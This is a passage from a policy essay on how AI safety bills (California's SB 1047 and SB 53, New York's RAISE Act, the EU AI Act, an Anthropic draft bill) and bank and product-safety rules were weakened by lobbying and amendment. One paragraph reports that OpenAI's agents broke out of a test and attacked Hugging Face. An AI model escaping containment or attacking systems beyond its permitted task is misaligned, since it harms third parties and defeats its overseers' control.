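Legislators removed the audits in early September and made many other cuts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways in which the bill had become narrower, and attributed the changes to "opposition concerns". The main duties now applied to developers with revenue above $500 million instead of $100 million. The Attorney General lost the power to update which companies the law covered. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from models they used internally, and could send the state confidential summaries instead.

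The table compares the bill Newsom vetoed with the strongest version of SB 53 and the version he signed. The last column follows the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release if the risk is unreasonable | None; publish a safety plan | None; publish and follow a safety plan |
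| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut down its models | Must disclose whether it can | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, even if nobody is harmed | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat; stolen model weights count even if nobody is harmed | Same deadlines; stolen weights count only if someone is hurt |
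| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on managing the risks |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |

For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation of SB 1047 would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. But SB 1047's penalties would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53 also penalizes a company for failing to publish a document. SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General ask a court to order a developer to stop a violation, and would have required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a frontier model.

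It is hard to know who asked for each of the September changes. Wiener's communications director told a local news outlet that the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics took part in discussions. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, he added that Anthropic gave technical help and that Wiener talked with TechNet, a trade group for large tech companies. Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his staff said they were unable to answer the reporters' questions about individual edits.

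The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists more than 40 supporters, including labour unions and the state Democratic Party, and eight opponents, most of them business groups. The public's side had therefore organised better than Olson's theory might suggest, but the opponents still got many of the changes they wanted. The possibility of a second veto probably affected the result more than the number of organisations on each side.

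The Assembly passed the final version of SB 53 by 59–7 and the Senate agreed 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 used the same computing threshold and exempted companies with lower revenue from most of its duties. Its much lighter demands seem to explain his change of mind better than its coverage does.

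### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. The bill's rules were stricter than those California adopted that September, and it prohibited large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

By a longstanding agreement, New York's legislators don't send a bill to the governor until she asks for it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that she can wait until the end of the year to ask for a controversial bill. She can then offer to sign if legislators promise to pass "chapter amendments", which change the new law early the following year. If they refuse, she can veto the bill, and they have to start again.

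Governor Kathy Hochul used this power to propose replacing almost the whole text with a near copy of SB 53. City & State New York (2025) reported that she at first treated this as her best offer, and that legislators couldn't accept such a weak version. They eventually secured a somewhat stronger one. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As signed, with the agreed amendments |
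|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Safety plans | Publish before releasing a model | Publish, but not necessarily before release |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Developers with the most duties | Defined by computing | Defined by revenue above $500 million |
| Oversight | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state AI office |
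| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The legislators' resistance had some effect, since the 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's usual 15 days and California has no equivalent of the new office. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), adds that the final act requires safety plans to explain how developers will handle various risks.

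Hochul wrote in her approval message that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", a reason for the rewrite unrelated to the companies' costs (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). Matching California also lets a company prepare much the same documents for both states, but it made the concessions Wiener had made in Sacramento the starting point for negotiations in Albany. A sponsor who weakens the first law of its kind may therefore weaken later ones too.

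Companies and investors also gave politicians a reason to avoid sponsoring such bills. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on elections. That November, while Hochul was still deciding on the RAISE Act, the group chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores had sponsored the act in the State Assembly and was running for Congress. Such spending can influence other legislators even if the target wins.

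### How the EU's AI Act became stricter

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal regulated AI mainly by its use, with strict rules for systems used for purposes such as screening job applicants. It included no separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

OpenAI lobbied against classifying all general-purpose AI systems as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. Meanwhile, its chief executive was publicly calling for regulation. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the act that didn't classify all general-purpose systems as high-risk but placed separate duties on the developers of the models underlying them.

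The member states also had to agree. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against the rules.

Parliament's negotiators refused to drop the duties, and the two sides reached a deal on 9 December after about three days of talks. The deal required all developers of general-purpose models to document their models. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The three governments got part of what they wanted, because companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, but the duties themselves are legally binding.

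ChatGPT had made voters and politicians care about general-purpose AI, and Parliament could demand more because it had the power to block the deal. Lawmakers also added the new duties to a large bill that most governments already wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024. If France, Germany and Italy had blocked the bill, they would have lost years of work on everything else in it. Wiener had no such advantage with SB 1047, because nothing else in that bill was important enough to stop Newsom from vetoing it.

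Combining subjects can delay a bill, as happened in Britain when ministers added copyright to their plans. Combining them worked in Europe partly because the larger bill was close to passing when negotiators settled the duties for general-purpose models.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

A company can also influence a law by writing the first draft. In October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Quartz (2026) reported that in June the company had called for moving "beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation".

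Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out the draft's main terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
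- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.
- Outside evaluators would check the developers' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.
- The law would override some state AI laws.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, the bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. That bill was a compromise. LawAI describes months of negotiation in which Obernolte struggled to find a Democrat who would support overriding state laws. Trahan said the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, persuaded her.

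In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that evaluators under Anthropic's bill would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so tightening the rules would take another act of Congress.

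Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, pointed out that judges would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft didn't require them to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because an official who can block any model could use that power to punish a company for its politics. When Anthropic published its June proposals, it was fighting in court against the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. A court could check for abuse while weighing both the risks of blocking a model and the risks of allowing it. The potential for abuse doesn't justify having judges weigh only the harm from blocking, or letting evaluators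 certify themselves.

Hashim acknowledged that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in places, including its rules on company security and on models that escape containment. In response to the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

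The leak probably helped the critics because they could object before any member of Congress had introduced the draft. By contrast, the public learned of SB 53's September cuts only about a week before the final votes.

### Whether legislators ignore compliance costs

One of the two LessWrong replies about legislation argued that legislators have much less reason than companies to care how hard a standard is to follow. The state bills partly support this. The California and New York legislatures both passed strict bills over the objections of some of the world's richest companies, which would never have voluntarily adopted rules like those in SB 1047.

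But legislators did consider the costs. The July amendments to SB 53 added a revenue threshold to avoid overburdening start-ups, and delayed audits because there were too few auditors. The bill's supporters also argued that it would cost companies little. A coalition led by the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called the requirements "minimal" compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed the bill on similar grounds, saying that it would formalize existing practices.

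The governors seem to have cared more about the costs than the legislators did. A governor answers for the whole state's economy, may hope for national office, and is a single person companies can focus on persuading. Legislators therefore have to anticipate the governor's objections. The legislature produced the September version of SB 53, but the governor's office had taken part in the discussions, and legislators remembered the veto.

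Making a law stricter greatly reduces its chance of adoption, though by less than the same strictness would reduce a voluntary standard's. SB 1047 came within one signature of becoming law, and a voluntary standard that strict would have come much less close to adoption. The bill that did become law required little more than careful companies were already doing.

### Whether the cuts removed what mattered

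Critics say the amendments took out the parts of these bills that would have protected people. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argues that legislators weakened every major provision of SB 53. Supporters say the amendments improved the laws by removing vague or unworkable rules.

The supporters are mostly right about the changes to SB 1047 between March and August 2024. Making companies publish uniform prices would have made few people safer, and a developer can't know whether it has followed "all" guidance from unnamed organisations. Those amendments made the bill clearer, and the new audits made it stricter.

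This defence works less well for what legislators cut from the RAISE Act or dropped between SB 1047 and SB 53. The ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk was the only rule in either original bill that directly prohibited a dangerous release. It was vague enough that a cautious company might have delayed a safe model. But legislators could have made it more specific, for example by naming the tests a model had to pass or letting a regulator do so. Removing it made the laws easier to follow mainly because companies had to do less to comply.

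Some other cuts may have made little difference so far. The audits cut from SB 53 would not have started until 2030, and six companies have promised under the White House accord to engage outside auditors by the end of 2026. But that promise is voluntary, and the audit requirement would also have bound companies that didn't sign the accord.

The narrower definition of an incident mattered within months, when a California official said that the Hugging Face hack in the summer of 2026 fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The hack would probably have been reportable under SB 1047, because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company. That bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The hack might also have qualified under the July version of SB 53, which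 covered a loss of control that damaged property, if the cost of repairing Hugging Face's systems counted as damage. OpenAI did notify the EU under the EU's own law, which had become stricter before it passed.

Cutting the reporting duty was a poor trade if the aim was to save companies money. Telling a state office about a hack costs far less than delaying a model, and the state can keep the report confidential. Companies may have worried more about lawsuits and bad publicity, but legislators could have addressed part of that concern by stating, as the EU's code does, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

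Wiener may still have been right to accept the whole package. Suppose he thought Newsom had a 20% chance of signing another bill like SB 1047 and a 90% chance of signing SB 53. The weaker bill would then have been the better choice if it kept more than 22% of the stronger one's protective effect. That depends largely on the companies, because SB 53 requires them to follow their safety frameworks but lets them decide how demanding those frameworks are.

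## How laws are weakened after they pass: the case of bank regulation

Bargaining over a law continues after the governor signs it. Regulators have to turn its general duties into detailed rules, legislators have to fund the regulators, and inspectors have to act on what they find. Companies can lobby at each of these stages, usually with fewer people watching than during the vote. Legislators can also amend or repeal the law later.

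Frontier AI laws are too new to show how much protection is lost this way, but there are early signs in other AI laws. Colorado passed a law on AI discrimination in 2024, and in August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. Bank regulation has a much longer record, and regulators publish figures on how strict it is.

### Capital and the Basel accords

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders and never has to be repaid, so it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A bank that funds $100 of loans with $8 of capital and $92 of borrowing can lose $8 and still repay everything it borrowed. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) that capital is a relatively expensive source of funding, so lower requirements may increase lending, but too little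 capital makes banks more likely to fail.

Regulators usually set a bank's capital requirement as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe loans count for less than risky ones. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of mortgages, the rules count them at 50% of their value, and the requirement is 10%. The bank needs $5 billion of capital. If regulators start counting the mortgages at 40% of their value, it needs only $4 billion. The capital required for the same mortgages has fallen by a fifth, although the official requirement is still 10%.

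Much of this system comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators from 28 jurisdictions. Its agreements, known as the Basel accords, have no legal force in a country until that country adopts them. The first, in 1988, set a common minimum for capital. The second, in 2004, let large banks use their own models to measure risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, Basel III raised the minimum for common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, and added a buffer of 2.5%.

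American regulators adopted those minimums in 2013. Two years later they added a surcharge for the largest banks that was stricter than the international version, so a standard can also become stricter when a country writes it into law.

### Turning a statute into rules

The main American law passed after the crisis was the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. It left most of the detail to regulators. The law firm Davis Polk counted about 390 rules that the act required, and five years after it passed, agencies had finished fewer than two-thirds of them.

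The Volcker rule, which bars banks from most trading for their own profit, was due in October 2011, but five agencies had to agree on the text, and they took until December 2013. Banks then had until July 2015 to comply. In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec examined the agencies' records from before they proposed the rule. Financial firms, their trade groups and their lawyers accounted for more than three-quarters of the meetings. Members of the public sent thousands of letters, but most were copies of the same one. Olson's theory of organised interests would predict this imbalance, which probably grows as the subject gets more technical.

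An agency that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Congress gave regulators until April 2011 to restrict pay packages that encourage bankers to take excessive risks. Regulators proposed rules in 2011, 2016 and 2024 but finalized none of them, so the requirement is still in the statute but has never restricted anyone's pay.

A less famous part of Dodd-Frank went through nearly every stage of dilution. It told the SEC to make oil, gas and mining companies disclose what they pay to governments:

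- **April 2011:** the SEC missed its deadline.
- **August 2012:** it adopted a rule, after the charity Oxfam sued over the delay.
- **July 2013:** a federal judge threw the rule out in a case brought by industry groups.
- **June 2016:** the SEC adopted a second rule.
- **February 2017:** Congress cancelled that one.
- **December 2020:** the SEC adopted a third rule, which lets companies combine more of their payments into a single figure.

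Companies filed their first reports in 2024, fourteen years after Dodd-Frank passed. Congress cancelled the second rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each chamber strike down a recent rule if the president agrees. Opponents of a recent rule may therefore need only 51 Senate votes to cancel it, even though passing the law behind it usually takes 60.

Lawsuits can also change rules without a judgment. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve (the Fed) said it would rework its stress tests, which estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession and help set their capital requirements. The Fed cited recent changes in administrative law. The next day, bank groups sued over the tests.

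### Budgets and spending bills

Legislators who can't repeal a rule may be able to keep the agency that enforces it short of staff. Dodd-Frank made the Commodity Futures Trading Commission responsible for most of the American market in swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments that depend on something like interest rates. Congress sets the commission's budget every year, and for fiscal year 2012 it provided about $205 million of the $308 million the administration requested.

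The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Dodd-Frank created, gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that it doesn't need Congress to approve its budget every year. This protected its funding for over a decade, but in 2025 Congress cut the maximum it can draw by nearly half. Independent funding means that opponents have to win a vote to reduce an agency's money, instead of just refusing to renew it, but a determined majority can still cut it.

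Spending bills can also repeal rules directly. Dodd-Frank required banks with federal deposit insurance to move some of their riskier swaps into separate companies, so that taxpayers would be less likely to cover the losses. *The New York Times* reported in 2013 that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to undo most of this requirement. In December 2014 Congress put very similar language into a bill that funded most of the government, so the requirement's defenders would have had to risk a government shutdown to save one technical provision. President Obama signed the bill, which repealed most of the requirement before banks had to comply fully.

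Attaching a measure to a larger bill helped strengthen the EU's AI Act. But anyone who can get their text into a bill can use this tactic, and a well-organised industry is more likely to have text ready when few people are paying attention.

### The last part of Basel III

The Basel Committee agreed on the final part of Basel III in December 2017 and wanted countries to apply it from 2022, a date later moved to 2023 because of the pandemic. The committee intended to make banks' risk calculations more consistent, mainly by limiting how far banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own models.

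American regulators didn't propose rules to implement the international agreement until July 2023, and they added to its terms in response to several bank failures that March. The rules covered banks with at least $100 billion in assets and would have applied in full from July 2028. The Federal Reserve estimated in *Agencies request comment on proposed rules to strengthen capital requirements* (2023) that the proposal would raise common equity requirements by 16% in aggregate.

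The regulators were already divided over the proposal for stricter capital requirements. The Fed's board voted 4–2 for it and the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, voted 3–2, according to regreport.info's *Banking agencies propose stricter capital requirements, seek comments by Nov. 30* (2023). The dissenters included Michelle Bowman at the Fed and Travis Hill at the FDIC. Bank groups ran television advertisements against the plan and prepared to challenge it in court.

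In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced plans to weaken the proposed capital rules in *The Next Steps on Capital* (Barr, 2024). The largest banks' capital requirements would now rise by 9%. Banks with $100–250 billion in assets would be exempt from all the changes except a requirement to count unrealised gains and losses on some of their bonds. Barr also planned to lower the risk weights on mortgages, and to calculate the risk of fraud and failed systems from banks' net fee income instead of their gross fees.

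Regulators never formally proposed this version. After Donald Trump won the presidency that November, Hill took over the FDIC and Bowman replaced Barr as the Fed's head of supervision. Both had voted against the 2023 proposal, and they were now in charge of its replacement, which came out in March 2026.

| Version | Change in the largest banks' common equity requirements |
|---|---|
| Proposal of July 2023 | About +19% (+16% for all the banks it covered) |
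| Barr's plan of September 2024 | +9% |
| Proposal of March 2026, Basel III part only | +1.4% |
| The same, with a lower surcharge for the largest banks | −2.4% |
| The same, with the changes to stress tests | −4.8% |

The 19% figure comes from Roland's *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks* (2026). The estimates for 2026 come from *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (2026), by Aiken, Barger and colleagues on the Fed's staff. A 4.8% cut is worth about $42.1 billion, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*.

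The fair comparison for the Basel III rule alone is between 19% and 1.4%. The last two rows include other rules, but they better show what banks will have to hold. Regulators could tell other countries that they were adopting the accord, and even that it raised requirements slightly, while changes to other rules more than cancelled the increase.

Fed staff had a reasonable argument for some of these changes. Stress tests and the new Basel III rules both require capital for trading losses and failed systems, so a bank could have to hold capital for the same risk twice. Aiken and colleagues expected the total requirement for those risks to stay about the same. That argument doesn't apply to the lower surcharge, which they justified on other grounds.

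It is also debatable how much of the retreat from the proposed 16% increase was a retreat from the accord. The Basel Committee had said that the 2017 changes shouldn't significantly raise overall requirements, and Barr acknowledged that the 2023 proposal had set risk weights for mortgages and consumer loans above the international standard. American regulators had proposed stricter requirements than the accord called for, and most of what they gave up was the excess.

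The process was still under way in December 2026. The Fed finalized its stress test changes on 30 September by a vote of 6–1, and it will now average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to vote on the Basel III rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*), nine years after the agreement.

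Delay in America also led to delays elsewhere. The EU postponed the part of the accord on trading risk, and Britain moved its start date for the package to January 2027. Both cited uncertainty about what the United States would do, since neither wanted its banks to face stricter rules than their American rivals. The same worry could slow any AI standard that depends on several countries adopting it together.

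### The 2018 law and Silicon Valley Bank

Congress can also weaken a law by applying it to fewer companies. In 2010, Dodd-Frank permanently exempted smaller companies from one of Sarbanes-Oxley's audit requirements. Dodd-Frank also required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets, but in May 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion, with votes from both parties.

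The law let the Fed keep applying the stricter rules to banks with $100–250 billion in assets, but in 2019 the Fed relaxed many of those rules too, including one that requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Bowman voted for the changes.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, benefited from both decisions. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, SVB's assets roughly tripled to about $211 billion. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

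Barr led the Fed's review, which came out seven weeks later. It first blamed SVB's managers for failing to manage basic risks. It then blamed the Fed's supervisors, who had been slow to recognise the bank's problems and to make it fix them. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Finally, the review blamed the weaker rules of 2019 and a change in the Fed's culture around the same time. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting against a bank.

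Bowman blames mainly supervisors. In a July 2026 speech published on the Federal Reserve's website, she argued that the number of open findings showed that more findings don't improve supervision. In October, she said supervisors had known about SVB's main weaknesses at least nine months before it failed (EconoTimes, *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says*, 2026). She had called for an independent review in 2023, and its first results came out this September. They mostly assess three earlier government reviews (Campbell, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, 2026), so they add little new evidence.

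Appel (2026) takes the opposite view in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, arguing that decisions by the Fed's board made SVB's failure possible. Both sides have a record to defend. Barr, who wanted stricter rules, had been in charge of supervision for eight months when the bank failed, and Bowman had voted for the weaker rules.

The best evidence against the rollback is the estimate in the Fed's review that, under the full version of the 30-day rule, SVB would have been about 9% short of the cash it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Shortfalls like these might have forced the bank or its supervisors to act sooner. Stricter capital rules would have helped less. If SVB had counted its losses on the bonds it was prepared to sell, its capital would have fallen by about $2 billion and still met the requirement. It also had about $15 billion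 of losses on bonds it planned to keep, almost as much as its shareholders' equity, but even the largest banks did not have to count those losses.

The rollback therefore probably made the failure more likely but wasn't its main cause. If the Fed's leaders encouraged supervisors to be less assertive, the rollback was also partly responsible for their hesitation. Bowman is still right that supervisors already had the power to act on what they knew, and a stricter rule does little if they don't enforce it.

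SVB's failure helped prompt the strict proposal of July 2023, which briefly reversed the direction of policy. Little of that response remains. The March 2026 proposals would require banks of SVB's size to count losses on bonds they might sell, with the change phased in over five years. Aiken and colleagues estimate that this would raise such banks' requirements by 3.1%, but that other changes would leave the requirements 5.2% lower overall. The industry regained its advantage once the public stopped paying attention, as John Coffee's account of financial reform would predict.

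### How much of the reform survived

Even so, large American banks are much stronger than they were before Dodd-Frank. According to Fed figures, their common equity rose from about 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12% in 2016. Aiken and colleagues write that large banks have more than doubled their capital since the crisis, an increase of over $1 trillion. A cut of $42 billion is small by comparison. Investment banks could leave the SEC's voluntary programme, but banks couldn't opt out of these rules. Years of lobbying have removed only a small part of the increase.

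A rough calculation shows what share of the original ambition lasted. Call the largest banks' requirement before the 2026 proposals 100. Those proposals would reduce it to about 95, while the 2023 proposal would have raised it to about 119. Because large banks' capital has more than doubled, assume that without any reform the requirement would be 50. The share that lasted is then

(95 − 50) ÷ (119 − 50) = 65%

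or about two-thirds. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Without reform | Full ambition | 2026 proposals | Share that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 50 | 119 | 95 | 65% |
| Half the rise would have happened anyway | 75 | 119 | 95 | 45% |
| A broader measure of capital | 50 | 109 | 94 | 75% |
| The goal was only to match the Basel accord | 50 | 100 | 95 | 90% |

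The second row matters most. Even without new rules, investors would have demanded safer banks after 2008. Banks also grew along with the economy, and the crisis had left capital unusually low to begin with. Nobody knows how much of the increase these factors explain. The third row uses the Congressional Research Service's figures for Tier 1 capital, which includes some instruments besides common equity. Its figure for the 2023 proposal is an average for all the banks covered, so it may understate the increase for the largest ones. All the rows use the capital banks hold to estimate what the rules require, so the result is better given as a range, from just under half to nine-tenths, than as a single figure.

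Two-thirds of the capital may also provide more than two-thirds of the protection, because the first extra dollar covers fairly common losses and the last covers only very rare ones. But capital was the most successful part of the reform. The rule on bankers' pay was never adopted, and the rule on moving swaps out of insured banks was gone before it fully applied. An average across all of Dodd-Frank would be lower, though there is no sensible way to average such different rules.

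Weakening a law after it passes can change which option looks best. In the earlier worked example, a strict law kept half its effect in the legislature and scored 5. If it lost another third after passing, its score would fall to about 2.3, slightly below the strict voluntary standard's 2.5. This comparison slightly favors the voluntary standard, because companies also weaken voluntary standards over time. Still, anyone estimating a law's value should consider what it will require in ten years as well as on the day it passes.

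### Why some rules last

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) found that major American reforms lasted after Congress passed them when they changed who had power and led companies to invest in the new arrangements. Dodd-Frank's requirement to trade standard swaps through clearing houses, which guarantee both sides of a contract, fits this pattern well. Clearing houses earn fees from the rule and banks have built systems around it, so few companies now want to remove it. An AI law that required outside audits might similarly create an auditing industry that would defend the requirement, though not necessarily the strictness of the audits.

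Fixed numbers are easy to enforce but tend to become outdated. As the economy grew, more banks passed Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold without becoming any more important, so they had a fair complaint and a reason to lobby together. If the threshold had been linked to the size of the economy, it would have been about $70 billion in 2018, but Congress raised it to $250 billion. The surcharge for the largest banks also rose because its formula used fixed amounts, and Aiken and colleagues cite that increase as a reason to cut it. When a number is outdated, opponents have a good argument for reopening the rule and can then ask for much more than a correction. The Fed is now drafting a plan to update its dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

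SB 53's thresholds are also fixed. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models with over 10²⁶ operations, and each will have a reason to want that threshold raised. More efficient training could also let a dangerous model stay below it. Since legislators cut the Attorney General's power to update the law's coverage, they have to pass another bill to correct the threshold, and companies can use that bill to seek any other amendments they want.

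Giving a regulator discretion solves this problem but allows later regulators to weaken the rules. The Fed could rewrite its capital rules without Congress, and it did so after a change of leadership. Congress limited this risk in one part of Dodd-Frank, the Collins Amendment, which is still law. It stops regulators from setting large banks' capital requirements below the general minimum for all banks, or below the levels in force in 2010. A regulator can raise requirements above that floor and a later one can lower them again, but going below it would take an act of Congress. For AI, a statute could fix a few basic duties, such as testing models before release and reporting escapes, and let a regulator decide which tests to use.

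The Fed also shows the limits of secure funding. It funds itself, mostly with interest on the bonds it owns, and has a large expert staff, which probably helps explain why it finished its main capital rules while poorer agencies fell behind. But financial independence didn't stop new leaders from changing course. A new AI office would probably have less money, less experience and fewer allies than the Fed, so two-thirds may be an optimistic estimate of what a strict AI law would retain.

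Legislators can at least make delay less attractive. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste, and barred companies from disposing of the untreated waste on land if the agency missed certain deadlines. Waste companies then needed the agency to finish its rules, and it generally met those deadlines, although it missed many others. An AI law could similarly require developers to get the regulator's permission for each new release if the regulator hadn't approved a set of safety tests by a certain date. The companies with the most lobbyists would then want the tests ready on time.

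## Laws that rely on industry standards: the case of product safety

After Dodd-Frank, agencies had to write hundreds of rules, and many came late or never. Legislators can avoid some of that work by using rules that already exist. The statute sets a general duty, such as making cribs safe, and a standards body supplies the detail, such as how far apart the slats can be. Most standards bodies are private organisations, whose committees include manufacturers' engineers, testing laboratories, consumer groups and sometimes regulators.

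Members of a standards committee know how companies make the product, and they can update a standard without waiting for a new bill. But the manufacturers on the committee are often the ones that would have refused a strict voluntary standard or lobbied against a strict law. The committee gives them another chance to weaken the rule, usually with few outsiders watching. Committees also tend to seek consensus, so manufacturers may not need a majority to hold up a proposal.

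In the earlier worked example, a strict law had a 20% chance of passing. Suppose leaving the details to a committee reduces opposition enough to raise that chance to 30%. The change is worth making only if the committee preserves more than two-thirds of the protection legislators intended, because two-thirds of 30% is 20%.

### The 1981 rule and table saws

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972 as an alternative to industry self-regulation, but partly changed its mind in 1981. Under a rule now in the U.S. Code's *Consumer product safety standards* section, the commission must rely on a voluntary standard, instead of issuing its own, if the standard would "eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury" and companies will probably comply with it.

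To regulate a product whose makers already follow a voluntary standard, the commission must find that the standard is inadequate or that too few companies will comply. It must also find that its own rule is the least burdensome one that would adequately reduce the risk. An industry can stop a rule that the commission is already drafting by producing an adequate standard. Since 1990, this has worked only if the standards body has given the standard final approval, so a promise to write one isn't enough.

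This gives manufacturers a good reason to write voluntary standards, as the threat-of-law model predicts, but much less reason to make them stricter than the commission would consider adequate.

Table saws show how long the process can take. Table saw users push wood by hand into a spinning blade. Around 2000, the inventor Steve Gass developed a saw that detects the electrical difference between skin and dry wood and stops the blade within milliseconds of it touching a finger. According to *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*, Gass spent several years trying and failing to license the technology to saw manufacturers. He and his colleagues therefore started their own company, SawStop, and in 2003 they asked the commission to require similar protection on all table saws.

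The commission formally began work on a rule in October 2011. In May 2017 it proposed that a saw should cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe approaching the blade at one metre per second. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* estimated that emergency departments treated 33,400 table saw injuries in 2015, about 30,800 of them probably from contact with the blade. According to the Federal Register (2025), the commission revised its proposal in November 2023 and withdrew it in September 2025, so there was still no binding rule 22 years after the petition.

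Meanwhile, the industry's voluntary standard had begun to require a better blade guard. ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule* reports that a study by the commission found no fall in injuries between 2010 and 2018. If the new guards had worked well, injuries should have started to fall by then, but this doesn't prove that the guards were useless, because people keep saws for years and many were still using old ones. The commission estimated that its own rule would have prevented or reduced the severity of more than 49,000 injuries a year. That number is higher than the 2015 figure because it includes injuries treated outside emergency departments.

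The saw makers had reasonable objections too. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* argues that the price of a table saw would more than double and that some manufacturers might leave the market. SawStop, which had asked for the rule, also owned patents on the technology, so its rivals might have had to buy licences from it. George Stigler's theory of regulation would predict this kind of request. SawStop eventually offered to give up one key patent once a rule took effect (Industry Today's *SawStop To Dedicate Key Patent for Table Saw Safety*), but it held others.

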